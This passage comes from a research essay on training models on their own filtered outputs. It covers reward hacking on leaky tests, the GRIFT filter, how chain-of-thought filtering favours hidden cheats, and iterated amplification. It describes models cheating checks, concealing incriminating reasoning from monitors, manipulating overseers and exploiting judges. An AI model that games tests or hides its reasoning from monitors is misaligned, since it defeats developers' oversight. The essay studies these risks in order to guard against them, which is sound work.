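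The study gives only weak support for the idea that selection causes sycophancy. When Africa and Mani sorted answers by score, the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 points from the lowest-scoring tenth to the highest. By their own proposition, selection should have little effect when the fault rate varies so little with score. In a separate test on reward hacking, training on one unselected answer often worked as well as choosing from up to 16.

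The two methods that increased sycophancy most don't select among answers. One has the model revise its own draft, and the other attaches a score to a single answer. The method that picks from varied answers lowered sycophancy slightly. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause is probably how the whole set of training answers differs from the model's usual output, although they think selection contributes. The comparison with unselected training is also uncertain, because that baseline always used the most likely token, while most of the other methods sampled at random.

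The source of the answers also mattered, and a more capable source doesn't necessarily improve a student's conduct. Self-training reduced reward hacking about twice as much when half of the training answers were replaced with those of an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the replacements came from a much larger Llama model, self-training hardly reduced reward hacking at all.

These findings may not carry over to the models that companies deploy. Africa and Mani created all the faults artificially, and a fault that comes from 20 examples may be easier or harder to remove than one that develops over a long training run. Self-training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, but had almost no effect on the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Model size may also matter. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward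 hacking did not fall in any of ten runs and rose by 23 points on average, the opposite of the result in smaller models.

### Habits as part of the demonstration

When a model is the demonstrator, the student can inherit its habits of reasoning as well as its answers. If the two models share a starting point, the student may also inherit preferences that no reader could find in the data. Human demonstrators have habits too, and a student that copies them may become biased or overconfident. This is compatible with the argument for imitating humans, which is only that the student will behave as people do. But that argument does not cover a student that faithfully copies a model whose reasoning keeps returning to how to satisfy a test, because the student is not imitating a person.

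RL with the same perfect check would still have some of this problem, because it usually rewards the whole passing output and so strengthens any thoughts about cheating that come before an honest answer. But in ordinary RL, the model trains under the same prompt it used to write its answers. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, training with the same prompt made the model cheat less, while training with the prompt removed made it cheat more. With a perfect check, supervised imitation of a differently prompted model could therefore be less safe than RL.

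A developer can avoid that particular risk by using the same prompt to generate the data and to train on it. Removing suspicious reasoning may also help if the developer can recognize it. To detect preferences hidden in ordinary text, the developer has to examine the model that wrote the data, because the answers may show no sign of them.

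## What remains safer about a fixed set of selected outputs

Some advantages of SFT don't depend on who wrote the demonstrations. In one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, every training example exists before the first update. A developer can search the dataset, fix a faulty test and delete bad examples before any of them affects the model. In RL, the model keeps generating new outputs during the run, and an output can change the model before anyone has read it.

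### Reading the data first

Reading a small sample is a quick way to find common faults. In Countdown-Code, 1.2% of the demonstrations that passed the test were cheats. At that rate, a reader of 250 random examples has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reading everything is rarely practical. DeepSeek-R1's second SFT dataset had 804,745 examples, which would take one person nearly 1,700 eight-hour days to read at a minute each.

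RL developers review data too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, gives guidelines on the safety evidence a developer should have before continuing a large RL run. The guidelines include cleaning the training datasets, partly with AI agents and partly by hand, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But an RL dataset consists mainly of tasks and tests, so a developer can review the tasks in advance but not the model's answers.

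Reading the outputs helps only if the fault is visible in them. A model that uses a leaked answer can write plausible working that leads to it, and this may look the same as an honest solution.

### Gradient fingerprints

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* describes a filter called GRIFT, which looks for cheats of this kind before SFT. It examines how each answer would change the model if the model trained on it:

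1. For each answer, GRIFT calculates the gradient that would make the answer more likely. To save computing, it uses small add-on sets of parameters in five of the model's layers, and compresses the result into a short list of numbers, the fingerprint.
2. A clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups.
3. An inspector reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and decides which group is cheating. In the experiments, strong language models stood in for a human expert.
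4. Each answer gets a score that depends on its distance from the two centres.

The researchers tested GRIFT on maths and programming problems whose prompts leaked the solution. In the maths problems, the correct answer was disguised as a problem ID. To find out which answers relied on the leak, they replaced the hint with a wrong one. If the model had solved the problem itself, it still gave the correct answer.

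They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the leaky problems with RL and stopped before cheating took over, after 10 steps on maths and 20 on programming. The stopped model then answered the training problems again. The researchers discarded the wrong answers, used GRIFT to select from the rest, and ran SFT on the selection. For comparison, they selected passing answers at random and with TRACE, an older method that cuts the reasoning short at various points to see how early the model can give the answer.

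In the table, a problem counts as "really solved" if the model gets it right with either hint. The "passed with leak" columns show accuracy when the prompt contains the correct hint.

| Training | Maths: really solved | Maths: passed with leak | Programming: really solved | Programming: passed with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped model, before SFT | 30.5% | 42.0% | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| SFT on a random selection | 32.0% | 45.8% | 15.9% | 54.6% |
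| SFT on TRACE's selection | 35.0% | 47.1% | 15.4% | 67.2% |
| SFT on GRIFT's selection | 37.1% | 45.7% | 23.3% | 32.8% |
| RL continued with the leak | 5.7% | 67.9% | 16.2% | 81.9% |
| Training without the leak | 48.4% | – | 36.5% | – |

GRIFT beat random selection by 5.1 points on maths and 7.4 on programming, and it improved on the stopped model in both. The difference between the two columns for each subject is roughly the share of problems the model passed only because of the leak. In programming, this share fell from about 30% to below 10% after SFT on GRIFT's selection. It rose to about 39% after SFT on a random selection, so an outcome filter alone made the programming model cheat more.

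GRIFT also helped on a set of multiple-choice logic problems, where the model could pass by guessing. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 53.5%, compared with 48.3% for random selection.

The results give some evidence that a single round of SFT limits the damage from a bad check. On maths, continued RL nearly destroyed the model's real ability, while SFT on randomly chosen passing answers slightly improved it. On programming, the two methods left real ability about equally low, but RL made the model rely on the leak much more than SFT did. However, the experiments weren't designed as a controlled comparison of SFT and RL, and the amount of training may have differed.

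Repairing the leak would have helped much more than filtering. Filtering with GRIFT closed only about 37% of the gap between the stopped model and clean training on maths, and 22% on programming. About 12% of the maths answers GRIFT kept still depended on the leak, compared with about 27% of the stopped model's correct answers on the test problems. If the training problems were similar, GRIFT roughly halved the share of answers that depended on the leak.

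GRIFT also gets worse once more than 90% of the answers are cheats, because the clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size. The researchers consider this less important in practice, since a developer would want to catch cheating earlier. But cheats can make up more than 90% of the answers to hard prompts while they are still uncommon overall, as in the earlier example of 2,000 programming prompts.

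### The inspector becomes part of the filter

If a developer trains only on outputs that pass the tests and satisfy an inspector, the tests and the inspector together form a new outcome filter. By the same calculation as before, SFT on fresh samples moves the model toward satisfying both. Any flaw in the inspector's judgement has the same effect as a flaw in the tests.

Suppose nine out of ten cheats in the median example are open and the tenth is hidden. A cheat is open if the model mentions it in its reasoning, for instance by noting that the only test is the list [3, 1, 2]. An inspector deletes every open cheat, misses every hidden one and never rejects an honest program. The table applies this to the earlier easy and hard prompts. On the easy prompts 30% of programs pass honestly, on the hard ones 0.1% do, and on both 2% pass by cheating.

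| Share of the training data | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All cheats, no inspector | 6.25% | 95% |
| All cheats, with inspector | 0.7% | 67% |
| Hidden cheats, no inspector | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Hidden cheats, with inspector | 0.7% | 67% |

On easy prompts, the inspector removes almost 90% of the cheating with almost no downside. On hard prompts, deleting the open cheats leaves few programs, so hidden cheats become seven times as common in the remaining data. A model that learns to match this data cheats on two thirds of its attempts at hard prompts, and the same inspector detects none of this cheating.

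Repeated rounds have a similar effect even if the inspector is less thorough. Suppose it catches 90% of open cheats and no hidden ones. Open cheats outnumber hidden ones by 9 to 1 at the start, but each completed round divides that ratio by ten. After three rounds, hidden cheats outnumber open ones by about 111 to 1. A developer who counts the cheats the inspector finds would see rapid progress, whether or not hidden cheats had become more common.

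Inspecting the data can still help, depending on what the developer does after finding a cheat. The developer can repair the test or drop the prompt with all its answers, instead of deleting only the answer that was caught. Hidden cheats on that prompt then gain no advantage over open ones. Some selection for hidden cheats remains, because prompts that produced only hidden cheats stay in the dataset. The developer can also keep one detector out of the filtering and use it only to test the finished model.

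### Filtering on written reasoning

Companies that train reasoning models look for misbehaviour in the models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this can work because the reasoning may reveal things that training rewards the model for keeping out of its final output, such as an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's September guidelines are meant to keep this monitoring possible. The Indian Express reports that, under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought during RL.

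OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that the rule exists because a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts and still misbehave if the reward depends on its reasoning. OpenAI had shown in earlier work that this can happen.

Deleting SFT examples because of their reasoning has the same problem. A filter that rejects an answer for an incriminating thought works like a reward of 0 for that thought. As in the example of open and hidden cheats, it would likely remove the open cheats and keep the hidden ones. OpenAI wrote its rule for RL, so filtering SFT data this way wouldn't violate the rule's wording, but it would defeat much of its purpose.

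Developers already filter on reasoning for other purposes, such as readability and soundness. These filters seem less worrying because they don't specifically reward a model for hiding bad intentions. More readable reasoning might even be easier to monitor, although it can still be misleading.

It is hard to decide whether to keep an honest program whose reasoning considers cheating. Training on programs like this made GPT-4o-mini cheat more. Deleting them might prevent that, but it would also teach the model to keep thoughts of cheating out of its reasoning. Using the same prompt for generation and training avoids this choice, unless the model thinks about cheating under every prompt.

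GRIFT doesn't fully avoid this problem either. It uses gradients instead of searching the text for suspicious phrases, but it calculates those gradients from the reasoning. Over repeated rounds, selection would favour cheating answers whose gradients resemble those of honest ones. The researchers tested a single round, so their results don't show how quickly this would happen.

A small amount of training pressure on a model's reasoning may do little harm. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning in some RL runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour), but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.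 OpenAI still expects strong enough pressure to reduce monitorability.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that RL at the scale of current frontier models doesn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. So the risk seems to come mainly from judging the reasoning itself, not from ordinary RL. One mild SFT filter is probably tolerable, but I wouldn't assume the same of many rounds of filtering that target the same kind of thought.

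Developers can also use the reasoning to evaluate a model without using it to choose training examples. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring monitorability during training and before deployment, and requiring a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. If a developer discards models that fail and trains new ones, that is also selection, but among a handful of models instead of millions of outputs, so it puts much less pressure on a model to hide its reasoning.

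### New exploits have to wait for the next round

A model doesn't generate outputs during an SFT round, so it can't discover an exploit by trial and error. In RL, if a model first succeeds at a cheat in step 100 of 1,000, the remaining 900 steps can reinforce it. SFT on data collected before the model's first success can't reinforce the cheat, which is why early data would have been safer in the LeetCode experiment from *From Rebound to Remedy*.

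The model also takes no actions while SFT is changing it. It acts only while the developer collects data, when its weights are fixed, so the developer can test that version first. This has become more important since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape their restricted environment. An SFT developer needs similar precautions while the model attempts tasks, but not while training on the recorded attempts.

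Both advantages last only until the next round, when the new model attempts the tasks again and any exploit it finds can enter the next dataset. McKee-Reid and colleagues found that letting the model reflect on its score and try again makes this more likely.

The gap between rounds still gives the developer a chance to notice a new exploit before the model trains on it. An RL developer can create similar gaps by pausing the run every 100 steps and reading the latest outputs, so the difference is largely in the schedule. But the RL model can still find an exploit and learn from it many times before the next pause. This can't happen with a fixed dataset, because nothing the model does after the data is collected earns a reward.

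New bad behaviour can still appear during a round on tasks outside the training data. In Countdown-Code, SFT on arithmetic puzzles alone increased cheating on ordinary programming problems, where the models had received no reward for cheating. A developer therefore has to test the trained model as well as inspect its data.

### Does imitation change a model less?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that SFT caused more forgetting than RL when the SFT examples came from outside the model. They trained models on a new task with each method and measured how much performance fell on unrelated tasks. SFT might seem gentler because it copies good examples, while RL searches for reward.

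The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Because training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method reached. RL improved performance on the new task while older abilities stayed nearly constant. SFT could reach similar performance on the new task, but only with much more forgetting, especially in maths.

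They then looked for something that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method, and the best predictor was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. To test this, they trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit is even or odd. Any digit with the same parity as the one shown counted as a correct answer. The network had already learned to recognize pictures of clothing, so the researchers could measure how much of that ability it lost.

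KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small experiment and 71% for the language models. The size of the change in the network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well.

Two further tests suggest that the training data matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate the correct labels that required the smallest KL change, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the other test, SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model reached the same trade-off as RL.

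### Fresh data or learning from failures?

At least two differences from ordinary SFT could explain why RL causes less forgetting. RL trains on the model's own recent outputs, and it usually lowers the probability of failed outputs. Lai and colleagues (2025) attributed the reduced forgetting to the use of failed outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues used four methods to test both explanations on the science questions.

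| Method | Whose outputs? | Penalizes failures? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The current model's | Yes | Little |
| "1–0 Reinforce" | The current model's | No | Little, similar to GRPO |
| SFT | Outside source | No | More |
| SimPO | Outside sources | Yes | More, similar to SFT |

"1–0 Reinforce" samples answers from the current model and runs SFT on the correct ones. Leaving out the penalty on failures made little difference, while using outside data made a large one. This suggests that on-policy data explains the difference, at least on this task. The SimPO result is weaker evidence against the penalty as an explanation, because its failures came from another model, and a model might learn more from its own.

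Failed outputs may still help a model learn the new task. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which training only by penalizing wrong answers often matched or beat standard RL on reasoning. That result is about reasoning ability, so it doesn't contradict the finding about forgetting.

For a model that trains on its own selected outputs, the most relevant row is "1–0 Reinforce". If the samples are fresh, filtered SFT forgets about as little as RL, which removes SFT's supposed disadvantage but doesn't make it safer than RL. It's less clear how much SFT forgets on a fixed dataset, which starts as the model's own output but becomes outdated as training continues. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't study methods that train on slightly old samples, and they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models.

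### The smallest change is not always the safest

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, of all the distributions whose outputs always pass a check, the one produced by rejection sampling has the smallest KL divergence from the original distribution. They prove a similar result for an idealized form of RL that alternates between finding the nearest successful distribution and fitting the model to it.

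The first result, applied to the median example, shows that a small change from the original model can preserve cheating. On easy prompts, 6.25% of the filtered data are cheats, and the data's KL divergence from the original model is 1.14 nats, slightly less than the 1.20 nats it would be with only honest programs. On hard prompts, 95% of the filtered data are cheats, and the divergence is 3.86 nats, while honest data would have a divergence of 6.91 nats.

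Training on honest, human-written solutions to the hard prompts therefore moves the model much further than training on its own filtered outputs. This may cause more forgetting, but it doesn't teach the model to cheat. Staying close to the original model is useful if that model behaves well on the task, but it almost never passes these hard prompts honestly.

How much a model forgets is also only a rough measure of its safety. The language-model benchmarks tested knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, but not whether a model would misuse its tools or hide a mistake. Training that preserves general abilities might also preserve good conduct, since the model learned both earlier, but the experiments don't test this.

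### Which safeguards protect which premises

A developer who trains on selected outputs can adjust the share of human-written data, the number of rounds and the strictness of the filter. The developer can also review the reasoning and restart each round from the base model. Only the human-written data brings back the human demonstrator that the original argument depends on. The other measures limit or monitor how far training moves the model, so someone still has to check that the starting model behaves well.

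A stricter filter can remove more cheats by being more accurate, but it can also keep a smaller share of the outputs, which allows one round of training to change the model more. Ideally, a developer would have an accurate filter and prompts on which the model often succeeds honestly.

| Safeguard | Premise it protects | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Large human-written share | The demonstrator is human, with human conduct and limited ability | Ferbach and colleagues prove that enough reference data limits drift over any number of rounds. Their experiments used images and did not measure cheating. |
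| Few rounds | Acts that are rare in the demonstrator stay rare in the imitator | The limit holds for a model that fits its data exactly, but real models can exceed it. In the GRIFT experiment, one SFT round did much less damage on maths than continued RL, though the comparison was not matched. |
| Accurate filter that keeps a large share of outputs | The imitator has no reason to exploit a flawed check | In Countdown-Code, removing the cheats before SFT kept one model's cheating near zero during later RL. GRIFT removed only some of the cheats. |
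| Review of reasoning | People can recognize when the model is a bad imitation of a human | OpenAI has shown that rewarding good-looking reasoning can teach a model to hide bad intentions, but found no clear harm from its accidental grading. Review without filtering avoids most of this pressure. |
| Fresh restart from the base model | The imitator stays close to a model of human text | *CUA-Master* uses restarts to avoid drift. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that SFT on an RL-trained model's outputs gave the same trade-off as RL, so a restart doesn't remove changes that the data carry. |

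## What this means for distillation in amplification proposals

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems that are far more capable than people but still act as people want. Each new model learns to imitate a person working with many copies of the previous model. IDA therefore depends on imitation remaining safe even when the demonstrator consists mostly of models.

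*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Cotra, 2018) presents Christiano's proposal as a way around a trade-off between safety and ability. A model that copies an expert is relatively safe because it stays within the range of human behaviour, but this also limits it to human ability. RL on long-term results can produce superhuman ability, but developers can't write a reward that captures everything people care about, and even a reward that is almost right could lead to disaster. Christiano proposes getting the extra ability from a person working with copies of the model instead of from a reward.

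### How the loop works

Cotra's example is a personal assistant:

1. A model called A[0] learns the job by imitating a person, H. Cotra assumes that it becomes nearly as able as H, which was well beyond the imitation learning of the time.
2. H does the job again with many copies of A[0]. One copy finds a time for the client's team meetings, another decides what to order for lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. H combines their results. This is amplification.
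3. A new model, A[1], learns to produce quickly what H and the copies produced together. This is distillation.
4. H works with copies of A[1], A[2] learns to copy that larger team, and so on.

A copy of A[0] can't do anything that H can't, but the copies are faster and many can work at once. Suppose H always consults ten copies of the latest model. A[1] then imitates a team of 11, H plus ten imitations of H. A[2] imitates a team of 111, and A[6] imitates a team of 1,111,111.

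AlphaGo Zero's loop has the same structure, with a search procedure in place of H, but the rules of Go also determine who won. Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses this difference in a critique of IDA that MIRI published with Christiano's replies. He argues that without an outside score, repeated amplification can only bring a model closer to what the team would conclude if it thought for a very long time. Christiano agrees, but he expects that even people with little time will eventually reach good enough answers. A developer who doubts this could add a success check, but that would bring back the selection that IDA was meant to avoid.

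### An induction with two conditions

The safety case works like a proof by induction. A[0] behaves well because it imitates a person, and two conditions carry this good behaviour from each model to the next:

- **Amplification:** if A[n] behaves well, so does H working with many copies of it.
- **Distillation:** if that team behaves well, so does the model that learns to copy it.

Cotra describes both conditions as probably necessary but not sufficient. She adds that at least some people must be able to keep solving harder problems by delegating parts of them.

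The argument for imitating humans supports the safety of the first model and, at best, the distillation condition. It gives no reason to expect a team to behave well just because its members do. Yudkowsky compares such a team to a bureaucracy whose members each work for one day and pass messages without anyone seeing the overall plan. If the team designs a machine that none of its members understand, their good intentions can't influence its purpose.

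Christiano replies that he doesn't assume good parts make a good whole. He thinks bad behaviour comes from specific optimization pressures, so he wants to start with weak agents that are free of them and combine those agents without adding any. This is reasonable, but it means the amplification condition fails if the way the agents work together includes a strong search for high scores.

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong questions what it means to preserve good behaviour. A spam filter is harmless partly because it can't do much. Each round of IDA gives the new model harder tasks and more options, so it isn't enough to show that A[3] would be safe doing A[2]'s tasks. Armstrong also points out that H depends on the copies to summarize information and predict consequences. They could steer H just by choosing which true statements to emphasize. They wouldn't need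 to conspire, because a bias shared by all the copies would be enough.

### Distillation by imitation or by approval

A developer can distil the team into a new model in two ways. In imitative amplification, the new model learns to match the team's answers. In approval-based amplification, the new model writes its own answers, the team scores them, and RL trains the model to maximize the score.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) compares imitation and reinforcement learning by asking what each would produce with unlimited data, model size and training time. Imitation would produce what Christiano calls HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a person who can consult other people, each of whom can consult others, and so on without end. HCH contains only people, so a developer can choose them carefully and tell them how to work. Hubinger accepts that they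 could still go wrong, by accident or on purpose.

Training for approval leads to a tree that is harder to analyse, in which people alternate with models that each maximize the approval of the team below them. To trust this tree, someone would have to show that none of those models games its score. Approval training also directly rewards a model for fooling H, which could teach it to hide facts when H inspects it.

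Hubinger also sees advantages in training on approval. People often recognize a good idea that they couldn't have produced, so an approval-trained model might be more useful and learn faster. But it might also learn to produce ideas that only sound good, and if those ideas take years to fail, the method will look better than it is.

Imitation doesn't rule out deception in the new model either, so Hubinger combines it with inspection by H and the copies. They might check that the model is myopic, meaning it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH, rather than by the output's consequences. Myopia could be easier to verify than honesty. Together, H and the copies are at least as strong as anything the new model has learned to imitate, but Hubinger warns that the model could become stronger than its targets, or hide its deception even from a stronger inspector. Training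 the model to pass the inspection might prevent deception, but it might also teach the model to look safe, as filtering on written reasoning can.

Even in the imitative version, a person doesn't have to answer every question. Hubinger suggests letting the model stand in for H some of the time, for example when it is confident. If H consults ten copies of the model, each answer comes from a team of eleven. If a real person fills H's role in one answer out of 100, only one team member in 1,100 is a person, and the safety case depends almost entirely on the induction.

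### Search can make the two methods equivalent

A year earlier, *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William Saunders, writing as William_S, 2019) had argued that the two methods are more similar than they look. It considers an imitative version in which H may work in any way. H can try many answers, ask the copies how good each one is, and keep the best, and the new model then learns to give that answer. In the RL version, the new model samples an answer, the team scores it, and training raises the answer's probability in proportion to the score. With unlimited computing and perfect distillation, both methods arrive at the answer that the team rates highest.

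Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this isn't imitation. He argued that sampling answers, keeping the best and training on it is a way of doing RL, because the method would work just as well with any reward function in place of the team's rating. In the terms used for language models, it is best-of-n selection followed by SFT. Shah's version of imitative distillation is to ask the team many questions and train on all its answers.

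Shah's version removes selection from the distillation step, but it can't remove a search that H does while answering. Saunders says a developer could tell H to do only limited searches. He thinks this might be hard to do without losing ability, and that researchers would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like. So the preference for imitation holds only for teams that solve problems by dividing them up, and it gets weaker the more they rely on generating candidates and picking the best one.

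Christiano, who invented IDA, wrote in the same discussion that he usually has RL in mind for the distillation step. Hubinger considers that version of IDA harder to trust.

### Why an imperfect copy can be a bad one

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano sees safety advantages in copying a user but has doubts about imitation. People and machines have different abilities, so a realistic machine can't copy a person exactly, and the closest copy it can manage may be useless.

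His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many measures, the robot that imitates the person best always fails. Its KL divergence from the person is log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks the blocks, the divergence becomes infinite, because the person never takes 10 seconds. Ordinary SFT also pushes the robot toward failure, since failures are the only demonstrations it can match.

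IDA makes this problem worse because its target is always a team that can do more than the learner. Suppose a team factors large numbers, gets 95% of them right, and answers "I don't know" to the rest. A new model that can't factor them still lowers its SFT loss by writing numbers 95% of the time, because the team usually answers with numbers. Nearly all of the model's numbers will be wrong. It should answer "I don't know" every time, but the team rarely does, so imitation discourages it. A copy of a more capable system can therefore be less honest than the original, even if every answer in the training data is correct.

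Christiano suggests going back to maximization, for instance by having a rater score how well each action achieves what the person intended. The slow robot would then get credit for stacking the blocks. But the model could exploit the score, which is Hubinger's objection to approval.

### Where selection for success enters

A developer can add selection to IDA in at least three places, and each one weakens the induction differently.

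The most familiar place for selection to enter is between amplification and distillation. A developer might ask the team the same question 16 times and train the new model only on the answer that passes a test or gets the highest score. This weakens the distillation condition because the new model copies only the team's most successful answers, and some of those may have succeeded by cheating, even if the team generally behaves well.

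H can also select while working with the copies. Armstrong describes an H who asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as one offers a plan that H likes. The next model learns to produce such plans quickly. Armstrong thinks that after a few more rounds, the models could be extremely good at manipulating H. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is manipulative, and H accepts 90% of manipulative plans but only 10% of honest ones. Each round multiplies the odds that a plan is manipulative by nine. If the acceptance rates stay the same, 87% of the plans are manipulative after four rounds.

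This kind of selection weakens the amplification condition, so even perfect imitation doesn't help. The new model copies a team whose way of working favours manipulation, even though H means well and the first copies are nearly always honest. Yudkowsky similarly worries that a team could end up searching for whatever its members approve of. Christiano agrees in the MIRI exchange that well-behaved agents can carry out a harmful optimization, and that amplification works only if it can add ability without such an optimization. Armstrong adds that H can also be the source of the problem. If H distrusts the people directing later rounds, H might conscientiously use the copies to manipulate them, and distillation would pass that behaviour on to the new model.

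The third place is the training of the judge. In approval-based distillation, the judge is H with copies of the current model, which supply the information H uses to assign a score. Saunders gives the example of a team that rates moves in an Atari game. To rate a move, H might ask a copy for the most useful information about its consequences, and that copy might itself have been trained to maximize how useful a judge found its information. If confident predictions get higher ratings than accurate ones, training favours the wrong answers, which weakens the distillation condition. It also weakens the amplification condition in the next round, when the new model advises H.

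Wei Dai pointed out that a long enough RL run would eventually sample an answer that exploits a flaw in the judge, and training would then make that answer common. Saunders agreed and thought imitation with search had the same problem. He hoped the judge could use more computing power on each new candidate, or reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but he didn't claim either idea was worked out. Dai suggested quantilization instead of maximization, which would limit the damage in each round but not over many rounds.

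### How faults add up

Even without selection, the induction has to hold very reliably, because each answer depends on many others. Suppose A[0] gives a harmful answer to one question in a million. H splits each question into ten sub-questions, and one harmful sub-answer is enough to make the whole answer harmful. If the rate of harmful answers in one round is ε, the rate in the next round is at most 10ε. After six rounds this upper bound reaches 10⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 1, so it no longer rules out any rate.

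This is a worst case, but the likely result isn't much better. A[6] stands in for a tree with a million people at the bottom, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault is about 63%.

Selection shortens this. If the developer also keeps the best of 16 answers in every round, and harmful answers score well, the rate can grow 160-fold per round. The limit then passes 1 in the third round.

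H can correct errors by putting each sub-question to three copies and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of 3ε² − 2ε³ if their faults are independent. With ten sub-questions, the fault rate in the next round is at most about 30ε². A fault rate of one in a million drops to about 3 in 100 billion after one round and keeps falling. Voting improves reliability as long as the fault rate is below about 3%, but it requires 30 consultations per question instead of ten.

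This result depends mostly on the assumption that faults are independent. Three copies of a model have the same parameters, so an unusual question that misleads one may mislead all of them. If one fault in ten is shared in this way, voting removes nearly all the others but leaves the shared ones, at a rate of one in 10 million per sub-question. With ten sub-questions, the team's fault rate is back to one in a million. From then on, voting no longer helps, because nearly every remaining fault is shared.

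| Round | Limit without voting | With voting, independent faults | With voting, one fault in ten shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | about 3 in 100 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 | 1 | practically zero | 1 in 10 |
| 7 | no limit | practically zero | 1 |

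If even a tenth of the faults are shared, voting adds only one round. Selection also makes shared faults more likely, because it favours any trick that works on many questions. The Countdown-Code model that cheated most used almost the same trick every time.

The table also leaves out any faults that distillation itself adds. If each new model added faults at a rate of 1%, which is easy to miss in an SFT loss, the limit without voting would exceed 1 in the third round. Voting can hold the fault rate steady only if distillation adds less than about 0.8% per round.

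Voting is also harder when answers are long. Three copies can agree on a number, but three good essays will all be different, so H or another copy has to judge which ones are acceptable. The vote then becomes a form of approval, and the judge can be fooled.

### Yudkowsky: how exact does the copy have to be?

Yudkowsky likes the idea of exact imitation. If a developer rewards any program that solves a Rubik's Cube, the program might also do something harmful that nobody checks for. His example is a program that uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer wouldn't write that program, because it would have all the programmer's properties, including those that nobody thought to test.

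Yudkowsky doubts that this protection would hold if the imitation were more than slightly inexact, and he thinks the kind of error matters. An imitation that behaves exactly like Christiano but is slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. But if the only guarantee is that people can't distinguish the imitation from a person, it could do anything harmful that people can't detect. Exact imitation may also take more ability than doing the task well. Beating a great Go player of the past is easier than playing so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference. He concludes that a developer would need a dangerously capable system before IDA could start.

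Christiano also estimates how hard it would be to find a dishonest imitator by testing. An imitator that gives a harmful message a one-in-a-million probability has to take only a millionth of its probability away from honest messages, so each comparison with a real person is extremely weak evidence against it. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 would take about seven million comparisons, or about 19,000 years of work if each one requires a person to think for a day. He guesses that a cleverer method could need only a fixed number of samples for each bad imitator.

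The two disagree less than one might expect. In the MIRI exchange, Christiano accepts that perfect imitation isn't plausible and says that IDA doesn't depend on it. He wants a smarter overseer that can see into the new model's reasoning, along with techniques for finding the situations in which the model would behave worst. If either proved impossible, he would largely give up on the approach. The protection in Christiano's version therefore comes mainly from oversight, which matters for the safety of imitation in general.

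### Corrigibility as a margin for error

Christiano's other reason for tolerating imperfect copies is corrigibility, a willingness to be corrected. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he argues that an AI system needs to want to keep people informed and in control, but doesn't need to learn human values exactly. He thinks the first is much easier to learn. A model can predict that a person wants it to turn off when they press the off button, or doesn't want to be lied to, without understanding that person very well.

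He also expects corrigibility to correct itself. A corrigible model with a slightly wrong idea of what people want will help them fix it, whereas a model with slightly wrong values will try to pass those values on. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of balancing on a beam. Small errors in distillation would then do no lasting harm, and the induction would only have to avoid errors too large to be corrected this way.

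Christiano admits that this is informal and that learned corrigibility can itself fail on unusual inputs, so it can't be the only protection against such failures. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai adds that H has to be trying to be corrigible, and that corrigibility may only seem easy to learn.

The ravine argument works better against random copying errors than against selection, because a flawed score pushes the model in the same direction every round, while random errors point in different directions. An outcome filter can also work against corrigibility directly. Suppose a model has to write a median function, notices that the only test is the list [3, 1, 2], and stops to ask whether it should add more tests. A corrigible assistant should do this, but the filter deletes the attempt because it hasn't produced a program that passes. A model trained on the remaining attempts learns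 to carry on without asking. The same filter would remove requests for help from the cautious imitator in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's theorem, and the theorem's guarantee depends on those requests.

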